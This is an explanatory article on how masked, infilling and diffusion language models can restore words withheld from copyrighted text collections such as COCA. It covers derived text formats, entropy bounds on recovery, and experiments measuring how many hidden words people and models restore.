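# Reconstructing withheld text with masked language models, and how much of a copyrighted work can be recovered

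## Masked language models and the practice of withholding text

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on either side. Google researchers introduced the best-known example, BERT, in 2018, and engineers still use models of this type to search and classify documents. Linguists and librarians often hold copyrighted texts that they would like to share for research but may not republish. As a compromise, they often release an altered version in which they blank out a few words, scramble the word order or replace each word with a code. A text with blanks closely resembles a masked language model's training data, so the protection the blanks offer depends on how well a model can fill them in.

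### How a model learns to fill gaps

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) takes its training method from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that dates from 1953. For each passage, the training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. This mixture reduces the mismatch between training and later use on ordinary text, where the mask token never appears. The network then processes the whole passage at once and outputs, for each picked position, a probability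 for every entry in the vocabulary. The program measures the error against the true tokens at the picked positions only, and adjusts the network's weights to make those tokens slightly more probable.

A masked language model might be given the sentence "The captain lowered the sails before the storm" with "sails" hidden. In this invented example, the model gives "sails" a probability of 0.50, "anchor" 0.25 and "flag" 0.0625, and spreads the remaining 0.1875 over the other 29,997 vocabulary entries. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. With logarithms to base 2, the error here is −log₂(0.50), or 1 bit. If the author had written "flag", the same output would have an error of 4 bits. More training cannot remove this kind of error entirely, because the surrounding words fit either token.

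BERT was trained on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. The books matter here because a network trained on a novel may have stored some of it.

Newer masked models follow the same principle on a larger scale. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented ModernBERT, which has versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). They trained it on 2 trillion tokens, hid 30% of positions because later work had found 15% too low, and enlarged the vocabulary to 50,368 entries. The most useful change for filling gaps is probably that the model can process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for older models. That is enough for a chapter of many novels, so a name missing from one page may appear on another page in the same input. ModernBERT has since become the usual starting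 point for single-language models, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model. A descendant called mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages, and *NeoMME* (2026) lists EuroBERT in the same family.

### Other models that fill gaps

Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Such a model would see only "The captain lowered the" and not the later mention of a storm. It might give "sails" a probability of 0.0625 (again an invented figure), which raises the error from 1 bit to 4. The two designs are hard to compare fairly because the models people use differ in size and training data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) removed those differences by comparing five matched pairs of masked and autoregressive models, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The masked models did better at classification and retrieval, and the autoregressive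 models did better at generating text. Restoring a missing passage draws on both abilities, so the result does not settle which design is better at it.

An autoregressive model can also learn to use the text after a gap. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) trained models to do this by moving a span from the middle of a training document to its end. The model still writes from left to right, but it has processed the text on both sides of the gap by the time it reaches the missing span. This technique, known as infilling, did not harm the models' ordinary left-to-right writing.

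A model trained specifically to fill gaps in text can do much better than a general-purpose one. *Apollo Restore* (McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-billion-parameter model trained to restore damaged Ancient Greek texts. On a sample of 200 gaps in papyri such as letters and receipts, where the researchers supplied the length of each gap, the model's first suggestion was right 44.7% of the time (averaged so that each gap length counted equally). Claude Opus 4.8, the best of three general-purpose models in the same test, scored 15.1%. A poor result from a general chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a gap is hard to fill.

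Masked diffusion models use the text on both sides of a gap, as BERT does, but can also write long passages. In training, the program hides each token with a probability *t* that varies between 0 and 1, so the model learns from texts with anything from almost nothing to almost everything missing. To fill a gap, the model predicts all the masked positions, keeps the most confident predictions, and leaves the others masked for another round (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't Iterate*). Examples include LLaDA, Dream and Google's Gemini Diffusion. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) introduced a newer model with 30 billion.

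The rounds matter when several words are missing. Suppose the author wrote "lowered the anchor and raised the sails", and both nouns are withheld. A model that fills both gaps in a single pass may well put "anchor" in each, because it chooses each word independently of the other. *PIG* (2026) calls this single-pass method parallel decoding. In sequential decoding, the model fills one gap, then runs again with that word in place to fill the next, so it needs one run per token.

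Most diffusion models must also be given the length of the gap in advance. Xu and colleagues gave LLaDA a word problem that added 13 books and 23 books, with a blank for the total. It correctly wrote "36" when the blank had two positions, but only "3" or only "6" when it had a single masked token and a space left over in the position numbering. *DreamOn* (2026) reports that when one sentence was missing from a short story, the fills also became much worse if the blank was far longer or shorter than the original sentence. People who publish a text with one placeholder per missing word therefore reveal useful information about the length of each gap, usually without realizing it.

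### Why people withhold text, and how

Copyright restricts how researchers can share large collections of text. In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets researchers copy protected works to analyse them by computer, but they may share the texts only with a limited circle of collaborators or with outsiders who check the quality of the research (Iacino, Kamocki and colleagues, 2024, *Legal status of Derived Text Formats*). Other scholars therefore have trouble repeating the study or building on it.

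A derived text format is an attempt to get round this. It is a version of the text from which somebody has removed enough information that people can no longer read it as a text, while a computer can still carry out at least one kind of analysis on it. The hope is that copyright no longer applies to what is left (whether it really does not is a question for the courts). Iacino and colleagues sort the formats into three groups:

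- **Statistical formats** give counts and other measurements, such as how often each word occurs in a book. The Google Books Ngram data are an example.
- **Transformative formats** keep the text but damage it, for instance by shuffling the words or by putting a placeholder or a grammatical label in place of some of them.
- **Model-based formats** consist of a language model trained on the protected texts, which the researchers publish in place of the texts.

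The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. In *Abgeleitete Textformate* (2020), Schöch, Döhl and colleagues pointed out that a novel with all its words in random order contains the same information as a table of its word counts. They found it more useful to ask what a format retains about each token, and listed seven things: its spelling, dictionary form, part of speech, meaning, relation to other words, position and frequency. In one version of their example, the first chapter of Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*, they shuffled the words within blocks of 20 but kept the blocks in order. A reader can no longer make out the sentences, but a computer can still track how the vocabulary changes through the book.

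Most formats also include the title, the author and similar details, because a scholar can do little with words of unknown origin. Anyone who wants the original can use these details to identify the book, then look for it or ask a model about it.

The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) is a large example of a text with gaps. Mark Davies, a linguist at Brigham Young University, built it from more than a billion words published between 1990 and 2019 in eight genres, from fiction to academic journals. *The COCA corpus (new version released March 2020)* lists about 123 million words from newspapers alone. Anyone can search the corpus online, and researchers can obtain a downloadable copy. In *Copyright question again*, Davies (2015) told a linguists' mailing list that he had "slightly altered" the downloadable text to avoid copyright problems. According to the notes to Kielipankki's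 *Corpus of Contemporary American English*, the copy distributed by the Language Bank of Finland, an @ sign replaces ten words in every 200. In a billion words, that makes about five million gaps and 50 million missing words.

*CCOHA* (Alatrash, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde) gives an example of such a gap from COCA's sister corpus of historical English, where Davies removed ten consecutive tokens in every 200. In a passage from Joseph Heller's 1979 novel *Good as Gold*, the missing tokens are *What about your condominium?” His father was taken*, and the text resumes with "off guard". Punctuation counts towards the ten, so only eight words are missing. Some look easy to guess, since "taken" and "caught" are the obvious candidates before "off guard". Nothing in the sentence just before the gap points to a condominium, although an earlier page of the novel might.

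COCA's gaps of ten consecutive words are also unlike the gaps in BERT's training. If the program picks 15% of positions at random, the chance that it picks a given ten in a row is 0.15¹⁰, or about six in a billion. At ModernBERT's 30%, it is about six in a million. For a diffusion model whose *t* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance is one in eleven, though mostly in passages where nearly everything else is missing too. Poor results from an ordinary masked model on COCA's gaps are therefore stronger evidence about the model than about how safe the missing words are from recovery.

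### Three routes to the missing words

Inference uses only the surrounding text, so it works even on a book that no model was trained on. It is limited by how much the context reveals about the missing word, which is why "taken" is easier to infer than "condominium".

Side information is anything in the release that concerns the missing words themselves. A grammatical label narrows the choice to nouns or verbs, and a word count shows which words must appear somewhere in the text. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) proposes releasing a shortened code for every word, which rules out all words with a different code. Even the length of a gap helps. When McGovern and colleagues gave their model the exact number of missing characters, its first suggestion was right for 43.2% of gaps in everyday papyri, compared with 33.2% without any hint.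 Far more is available for the Heller passage, since Alatrash and colleagues found the sentence intact in the corpus's own search results. The website's daily search limit would slow down someone who wanted the whole corpus, but would hardly affect someone who wanted one paragraph.

A model can recover text from memory if it was trained on the work and stored some of it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of a book excerpt repeated 128 times in the training data. Given the preceding 100 tokens, an infilling model had about a 20% probability of producing the next 32 tokens exactly, compared with about 0.02% for a left-to-right model. However, the passage includes a long run of numbers counting down, and a model could continue some of that without having been trained on the book.

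This difficulty is general, because a correct word looks the same whether the model memorised it or inferred it from context. A negative control addresses this by running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised. For their stone inscriptions, McGovern and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, excluding every test inscription that shared 25 consecutive characters with the training collection. On the remaining 1,482 inscriptions, the model's top twenty suggestions included the right answer for 61% of gaps of up to ten characters. Memory of those particular inscriptions can explain little of that score. However, inscriptions contain far more set phrases than a modern novel does.

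### Measuring recovery

The strictest measure is exact match, which counts a token as recovered only if the model's first choice is the missing token. The recovery rate is the share of withheld tokens recovered this way. Researchers still have to define what counts as exact. McGovern and colleagues, for instance, ignore spaces and punctuation when they compare answers.

Top-*k* accuracy is a less strict measure that counts a success if the right answer is among the model's *k* best suggestions. In the captain's sentence, "flag" would fail at *k* = 1 and pass at *k* = 3. On papyrus gaps of up to ten characters, McGovern and colleagues report 60.3% for the first suggestion and 80.6% for the top twenty. The longer list helps an expert who can pick from it, but it may not help somebody who wants to rebuild a book automatically, particularly if the twenty suggestions are for single tokens. A ten-token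 gap would then have 20¹⁰ possible fillings, or about ten trillion.

Neither figure measures whether the correct words are consecutive, so it helps to also report the longest run of correct words. Five correct tokens out of ten could be half a sentence, or they could be "the", "of", "and" and two commas. Long runs are also much rarer than single correct tokens. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it restores a whole ten-token gap about 11% of the time. Length also matters legally, because the EU's highest court has held that eleven consecutive words can be enough for copyright protection.

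Some studies instead measure the quality of the replacement text. Their scores don't show how much of the original was recovered, because a replacement can get full marks while sharing hardly a word with it. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and other narratives and rated how well the models' replacements fitted. Gemma-2-2B scored highest, with 4.02 out of 5, ahead of models more than ten times its size.

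Averages also depend on which gaps are in the test. In the Greek data, about 69% of the gaps were one to three characters long. When McGovern and colleagues included gaps of up to 20 characters and gave every length equal weight, the same model's accuracy on first suggestions fell from 60.3% to 43.2%.

The choice of denominator can distort a result even more. If the publisher withheld a share *w* of the work and the recovery rate is *r*, the share of the work the user has is 1 − *w*(1 − *r*). The table gives some values.

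| Share of the work withheld | Nothing recovered | 40% of withheld tokens recovered | 80% of withheld tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as in COCA) | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 15% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| 100% (every word in code) | 0% | 40% | 80% |

Even without a model, a COCA user already has 190 of every 200 words, in the right order. A report that a model had "reconstructed 97% of the text" could therefore describe a mediocre result on COCA or a very good one on a text with 15% of its words missing.

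## Theory: how far the surrounding words determine a missing one

Some gaps in a text can be sensibly filled in only one way, and others in thousands. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures this difference. The measure sets a limit on what any model, whatever its size or design, can recover by inference from the surrounding words.

### Entropy

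Entropy is the average uncertainty about something unknown, in bits. For a missing word X, with a probability p(x) for each word x in the vocabulary, the definition is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A missing word that could only be "taken" has an entropy of 0 bits. With equally likely candidates, the entropy is 1 bit for two words, 2 bits for four, and 14.9 bits for 30,000, the size of BERT's vocabulary. Entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability, which is also the error measure used in training, so a model whose probabilities are exactly right has an average error equal to the entropy.

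The invented probabilities for the captain's sentence have an entropy of 4.5 bits, of which "sails", "anchor" and "flag" contribute only 1.25. The rest comes from the small probabilities assigned to the other 29,997 words, almost none of which would ever appear there.

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about X once the context Y is known. If the context leaves one candidate for half the gaps in a text and four equally likely candidates for the other half, the uncertainty is 0 bits for the first group and 2 bits for the second, so the conditional entropy is 1 bit. Extra context never raises this average, but it can raise the uncertainty about a particular word, for instance if a reader who was sure of "sails" learns that the ship is a steamer.

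Joseph Heller wrote "condominium", so the word in the novel is already fixed, but the probabilities describe how often writers would continue a passage like this one with each possible word. Entropy is therefore a property of a kind of writing and applies to a single book only on average.

### Estimates for English

Shannon measured the entropy of English with a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A volunteer saw a stretch of text from a book and guessed the next character, out of 26 letters and the space, until the guess was right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. These counts carry the same information as the text, because an identical twin of the volunteer, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the counts back into the text. If nearly all the counts are 1, the volunteer could predict nearly every character from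 the text before it.

When the volunteer could see the preceding 100 characters, Shannon calculated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 for random characters. The average word has 4.5 letters and a space, so the range is 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word, equivalent to choosing among about 10 to 140 equally likely words. A guess shows which character the volunteer thinks most likely, but not how much more likely than the others, so Thomas Cover and Roger King asked volunteers to bet on the next character instead. Their 1978 estimate was about 1.3 bits per character.

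A language model can do the same guessing task and give a probability for every possible answer. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) used four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to predict web pages one token at a time. The models' average error cannot be lower than the real conditional entropy, so it is an upper bound on that entropy. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's range.

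In the new data, the entropy does not level off around the point where Shannon thought it did. The models' average error kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or some 1,800 words, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. One simple explanation is that distant text merely helps a model identify something like the topic. Scheibner and colleagues argue that, if so, the uncertainty left once the topic is known would have to be under half a bit per character, or a handful of bits per word. Whether or not that explanation is right, long context helps somewhat in guessing words. A publisher who blanks out ten words in every 200 leaves nearly all of that context in place, more than one who releases only isolated paragraphs.

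As the context grows, a rising share of tokens become almost perfectly predictable, which accounts for about half the fall in average uncertainty. The other half comes from a slow decline in uncertainty about the remaining tokens. The near-certain tokens probably include many names and phrases that have already appeared in the text, though the measurements do not identify them.

Poetry was clearly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and adding more context eventually stopped helping. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether poems are less predictable by nature or whether the models had trained on too few of them.

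The average error is an upper bound on the entropy of English only if the model has not trained on the test text. A model that has memorised a page can predict even its surprising words with near certainty. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also collected dated BBC news articles, so that they could test models on text too recent to be in the training data.

DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla models gives another estimate. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.667 bits per byte on a collection of web pages. A byte is roughly a character in English, so this is close to the bottom of Shannon's range. The researchers also extrapolated the error to a model of unlimited size with unlimited training data, and got 1.69 nats (about 2.4 bits) per token. This remaining error may be the true entropy of the text, or it may include features of language that this kind of model would never learn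 at any size.

### Context on both sides

All these figures come from predicting forwards. Shannon also had the volunteer guess backwards, from a known passage to the character before it. The volunteer found this much harder but scored only slightly worse. In theory the two directions are equally informative on average, so the text after a gap is about as informative as the text before it, and a gap-filling model can use both.

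Sergio Verdú and Tsachy Weissman gave the resulting uncertainty a name, erasure entropy, in *The Information Lost in Erasures* (2008). It is the conditional entropy of one symbol given all the others:

H⁻ = H(X₀ | …, X₋₂, X₋₁, X₁, X₂, …)

The entropy rate of a text is the average uncertainty about a symbol given only the symbols to its left, X₋₁, X₋₂ and so on. Erasure entropy also uses the symbols to its right. Extra context never raises the average uncertainty, so erasure entropy cannot exceed the entropy rate.

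A toy language with only two words, where each word has a 90% probability of repeating the previous one, illustrates the difference. A reader who sees only the text before a gap has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the missing word. If the reader also sees the text after the gap, the words on either side match 82% of the time, and the missing word then has a 98.8% probability of being the same as both. In the other 18% of cases, the two words are equally likely. The average uncertainty with both sides visible is 0.26 bits, just over half the one-sided figure.

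If ten words in a row are missing from the toy language, the uncertainty is 4.16 bits for the whole gap, or 0.42 per word, so most of the advantage of seeing both sides is lost. The first word after the gap helps predict the last missing word or two, but hardly helps with the first. Words in English can depend on more distant words than this, but in Heller's sentence, too, "off guard" almost determines "taken", which is right next to it, and doesn't help predict "condominium". Erasure entropy therefore describes a text with scattered single blanks well, but underestimates the uncertainty in COCA, the corpus with ten missing words in every 200.

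### From uncertainty to errors

A publisher who knew the conditional entropy of the missing words would still not know how many of them a model could restore. What follows directly is a minimum number of errors, through a result known as Fano's inequality:

H(X|Y) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(V − 1)

Here P is the share of gaps that a method gets wrong, V is the vocabulary size, and h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability P. To get from the method's guess to the true word, someone must learn whether the guess is right, which takes h(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, they must also learn which of the other V − 1 words is correct, which takes at most log₂(V − 1) bits. Together, these must cover all the uncertainty that the context left.

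Suppose 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the vocabulary has 30,000 words, so that log₂(V − 1) is 14.87. At an error rate of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.47 + 1.49 = 1.96, just below the required 2 bits. The inequality holds only from about 10.2% upwards, so any method must get at least about 10% of such gaps wrong.

In practice the error rate would probably be much higher than this minimum. Reaching it would require one word to have a probability of about 90% and the 29,999 others to share the rest evenly, and real sentences do not have such probabilities. Four equally likely candidates also give 2 bits of entropy, and then even the best possible method is wrong 75% of the time. This is the worst case for that method, so its recovery rate at 2 bits can be anywhere from 25% to 90%. The captain's sentence has more than twice as much entropy, yet if the invented probabilities were correct,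 the guess "sails" would be right half the time.

An average also combines very different kinds of words. In *TRIM* (2024), Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo give the example "I went to the marathon in the city center", which becomes "went marathon city center" without its function words. The missing "to", "the" and "in" are easy to restore, but "I" is not, because anybody could have gone. To rank 127 function words by ease of recovery, they masked each one where it occurred in 100,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and used RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, to compute the probability of the true word minus that of the most likely alternative. A large positive difference means that the context leaves little doubt about the word. If a release withholds every tenth word, many of the missing words will be easily recovered articles and prepositions, so the average recovery rate can be high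 even when names and pronouns remain hard to recover.

### Ten missing words

The chance of restoring a whole gap falls quickly as the gap gets longer. If a model gets each word right with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it restores all the words in a ten-word gap with probability *a*¹⁰. The last column of the table shows what is possible without assuming independence.

| Accuracy per word | Whole gap restored, if errors are independent | Whole gap restored, lowest and highest possible |
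|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0% to 70% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% to 90% |
| 98% | 82% | 80% to 98% |

COCA has about five million gaps. At 98% accuracy per word, and if errors were independent, about 900,000 of them would still contain at least one error.

A model's errors tend to bunch together, because some passages are formulaic and others are not, and because one wrong word makes the model more likely to get its neighbours wrong. The ranges in the table show how much this can matter. The highest values apply if all the errors fall in the same gaps, and the lowest if they are spread as thinly as possible. Suppose half the gaps are in boilerplate, which the model always restores, and in the other half it gets each word right 40% of the time. Its accuracy per word is 70%, but it restores half the gaps completely, compared with 3% if its errors were independent. Accuracy per word is therefore a poor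 guide to how many whole passages somebody could rebuild.

Uncertainty adds up as well, though more predictably. If each word leaves 2 bits of uncertainty once the ones before it are in place, the whole gap has 20 bits, as much as a choice among a million equally likely passages. (Side information such as a truncated hash can cancel some of these bits.)

#### Why separate predictions may not fit together

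A model that fills all the blanks in a single pass may put "anchor" in both gaps of "lowered the … and raised the …". Suppose that only three pairs of nouns are possible:

- "anchor" and "sails", with a probability of 40%
- "sails" and "anchor", 30%
- "flag" and "anchor", 30%

The most likely first noun is "anchor", at 40%, and the most likely second noun is also "anchor", at 60%. Choosing each noun separately gives "lowered the anchor and raised the anchor", which gets half of the nouns right on average but is never right as a whole. The best joint choice, "anchor" and "sails", restores the whole phrase 40% of the time but gets only 40% of the individual nouns right. Choosing separately therefore gives the highest recovery rate per word, but the resulting sentence is nonsensical, so the joint choice is better for someone who wants to read the book.

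Filling one gap at a time avoids this, but a masked language model learns to predict each word from the others, and nothing in its training forces these predictions to be consistent. For example, it might give "anchor" a 90% probability as the first noun when the second is "sails", but only 10% when the second is "anchor". For the second noun, it might give each word 50% whatever the first one is. No joint distribution over the two nouns can have both properties, because if the first noun carries no information about the second, the second carries none about the first. The restored text can then depend on which gap the software fills first.

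Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, point out that masked models do not explicitly define a probability distribution over language, so they are not strictly language models. They looked for ways to construct a joint distribution for two tokens, a case small enough to calculate exactly. The method that worked well was to find the joint distribution whose conditional predictions come closest to the masked model's, and its predictions were occasionally better than the original model's. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 have 900 million combinations, but ten have about 6 × 10⁴⁴, which is too many to list for a COCA gap.

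Autoregressive models avoid this difficulty by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on, which always produces a valid joint distribution. A model trained for infilling does the same, but its input also includes the text after the gap. The resulting probabilities are consistent with one another, though they can still be wrong.

### The limit of the text and the limit of the model

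A model's loss is its average error on a text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* divides it into two parts. The first is the entropy of the human writing, which is the lowest loss any model could reach, and the second is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Suppose that "taken" and "caught" are equally likely before "off guard", and a model gives them 80% and 20%. Its average loss is 1.32 bits, of which 1 bit is entropy and 0.32 comes from the model's inaccurate probabilities. A better model could remove the 0.32 but would still guess the right word only half the time, so a lower loss does not always mean more recovered words.

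The text's share of the uncertainty also depends on which parts of the work are released. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the uncertainty that limits any model into a part that more context would resolve and a part inherent in the task. An earlier page of Heller's novel might make "condominium" an obvious guess, but it is hard to think of one that would decide between "taken" and "caught".

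Nobody can observe the two parts of the loss separately on real text. But when several models predict the same text, its entropy is the same for all of them, so any difference in their losses comes from the models. OpenAI published figures of this kind in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use them to agree on shared safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the cross-entropy loss in nats (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

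*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The first rate raises the typical probability of a correct token by about 2% a year, and the second by about 17%. For a run of ten tokens, a year at the first rate makes the correct sequence about 1.25 times as probable, and a year at the second makes it nearly five times as probable.

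So the older models' loss was still some way above the minimum set by the text, at least for code. If an attempt to restore a text failed in 2023, the cause may have been the model of the time more than the text. It is unclear from these figures how much further models could improve, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code either.

The curve itself is open to some doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. It also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and losses per token are not directly comparable when the tokens have different lengths. But that change came in 2024, too early to explain a break in 2026. Anthropic's own curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring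 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time, so OpenAI's figures are not the only evidence of falling losses. Each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

Models can also improve at tasks while their loss stays the same. According to Faisal, Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of about 0.902 to 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training. Some of this improvement may carry over to damaged texts, since a model that reasons before it answers can try several fillings and check each against the sentence that follows. Reasoning may help the model make better use of what it has already learned, though it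 cannot bring the loss below the entropy of the text.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to novels. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared the base versions of 19 open models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so a model that predicts code well usually predicts other text well too. The correlation was sometimes weaker for individual datasets, and a single company's code is a fairly unusual dataset. Code has strict syntax and must repeat its variable names exactly, while a novelist can call the same man "his father", "the old man" or "he". A gain of 0.156 nats on code could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gain on fiction.

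OpenAI's test also gives the model only the text before each token, whereas someone restoring a novel has the text on both sides of the gap. And because the company kept the test code out of training, the loss doesn't measure how much the model has memorised from books. Two models with the same loss on this code could reproduce very different amounts of *Good as Gold* from memory.

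## Experiments that hide words and count how many are recovered

Nobody knows the entropy of a particular novel, but anyone with the complete text can hide part of it, have a person or a model fill the gaps, and count the correct answers. Psychologists did this with volunteers long before language models existed. Scores vary greatly, mostly because of which words are hidden and what other text is available.

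### Human guesses

Wilson Taylor, an American journalism researcher, introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how easy a text is to read. The tester blanks out words at regular intervals, such as every fifth word, and counts how many blanks readers fill with the exact original word. Readers restore more words in texts they find easier.

Four years later, in *The Reconstruction of Mutilated English Texts* (1957), George Miller and Elizabeth Friedman studied damage to individual characters. Typing and transmission errors cause this kind of damage, which usually leaves part of each word in place, and those parts can help a great deal in restoring the text. In a test that Claude Shannon cited, six people restored an average of 93% of "FCTSSTRNGRHNFCTN", a phrase with about half its characters missing. But they may have recognised the original, "fact is stranger than fiction", as a familiar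 saying, a problem that also affects tests of language models.

In *The effectiveness of context before, after, and around a missing word*, Rubin (1976) gave 36 students short stories and had them guess every tenth word. Students who saw only the text before each gap got between 30% and 41% of the words exactly right, depending on the story. Those who saw only the text after it got between 21% and 25%. Others, who saw the text before the gap and a single word after it, got between 50% and 52%.

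Twelve more students saw only the word after the gap and guessed just 4.8% of the missing words. Rubin calculated that if the two clues worked independently, students who saw both the earlier text and the next word would be right about 39% of the time. They did better because the next word rules out most of the half a dozen words that the earlier text might suggest. In COCA's ten-word gaps, only the last missing word has a visible word right after it.

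The students did much worse with the text after the gap than with the text before it, although in theory the two are equally informative on average. Rubin concluded that human guesses are not a valid measure of information in the statistical sense. People rarely practise reading backwards, so their scores may understate how much the text after a gap can help a model.

### How accuracy falls as more words go missing

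Researchers can repeat the test on any number of gaps with a masked language model. Wettig, Gao and colleagues trained large BERT-style models with different shares of the tokens hidden in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022). They then measured how well each model predicted hidden tokens when the share hidden was the same as in its training. They reported perplexity, which converts the average error in bits into a number of equally likely candidates.

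| Share of tokens hidden | Perplexity | Average error per token | Chance that both neighbouring tokens are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.7 | 4.1 bits | 72% |
| 40% | 69.4 | 6.1 bits | 36% |
| 80% | 1,141 | 10.2 bits | 4% |

The last column, which follows from hiding tokens at random, probably explains much of the increase. When "Hong" is hidden but "Kong" is visible, a model can recover the missing word with little help from the rest of the sentence. When both are hidden, it must infer from the wider context that the passage is about Hong Kong. Wettig and colleagues found that raising the masking rate from 15% to 40% made such fixed phrases about eight times as likely to be hidden entirely.

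COCA withholds only 5% of its text, but eight of the ten words in each gap have no visible word next to them, and the other two have one. The share of a text that is missing is therefore a poor guide to how hard the gaps are to fill, unless one also knows how they are arranged.

Like entropy, perplexity is an average, so a value of 17.7 doesn't mean the model's first guess is right one time in 18. The figures also come from a dated design. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time and predicted each hidden token separately. Wettig and colleagues inferred from the result at 80% that such a model cannot rebuild a text from independent predictions.

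Krishna (2026), in *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, reports the accuracy of masked diffusion models on texts with half their tokens hidden. The models have only about 5 million parameters. After some initial training, each was trained on about 131,000 tokens of the relevant kind of text, whereas ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

Krishna compared them with a method that uses no neural network. For each gap, the method takes up to two visible tokens on either side, finds which tokens most often occurred at the same distance from each of them in the training text, and combines the results. If all four neighbours are hidden, it uses how common each token is overall.

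| Test text | Counting: first guess correct | Counting: answer in top 64 | Neural model: first guess correct | Neural model: answer in top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple children's stories) | 28% | 76% | 34% | 79% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 16% | 48% | 12% | 44% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 14% | 52% | 8% | 45% |

The neural model was right more than four times as often on children's stories as on news, with the same design and the same share of tokens hidden. On Wikipedia and news, it did worse than a method that counts nearby pairs of tokens. These scores understate what a large model can do, because it has learned far more about English than a model can learn from 131,000 tokens.

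Krishna also ran a control to find the source of the counting method's success. Krishna measured how much the method reduced squared error compared with a baseline that always predicts the overall token frequencies. In normal text, the average reduction was 13.2% for TinyStories, 5.2% for Wikipedia and 4.0% for news. When Krishna shuffled the tokens within each passage, the average reduction was at most 0.0042%. The shuffled passages contained the same tokens, so nearly all of the gain had come from their order.

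This is mildly encouraging for publishers who release texts with the words shuffled. But Krishna ran the control at only one corpus size and one masking rate, and the method uses no context more than two tokens away. A large model might recognise the topic of a shuffled passage, or even its source book, and this test cannot rule that out.

### Function words, content words and names

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues ranked function words by how easily they could be recovered, removed the 25 easiest from a collection of texts, and trained four small models to put them back. This removed about 19% of the tokens and left no markers in their place. The models had between 139 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and all scored at least 82.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing words and wrongly inserted ones. These scores are close to a best case because the researchers chose words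 that were easy to recover.

Names are much harder to recover. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) masked names, dates and similar details in Wikipedia biographies, then used a 335-million-parameter infilling model to fill them back in. The model restored 6.3% of them exactly. In judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, it restored none of the direct identifiers, the details that identify a person on their own.

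| Missing words | Who or what filled the gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 easiest function words | Small models trained for the task | F1 of at least 82.8 |
| Every tenth word of a story | Students with the text before and one word after | 50% to 52% correct |
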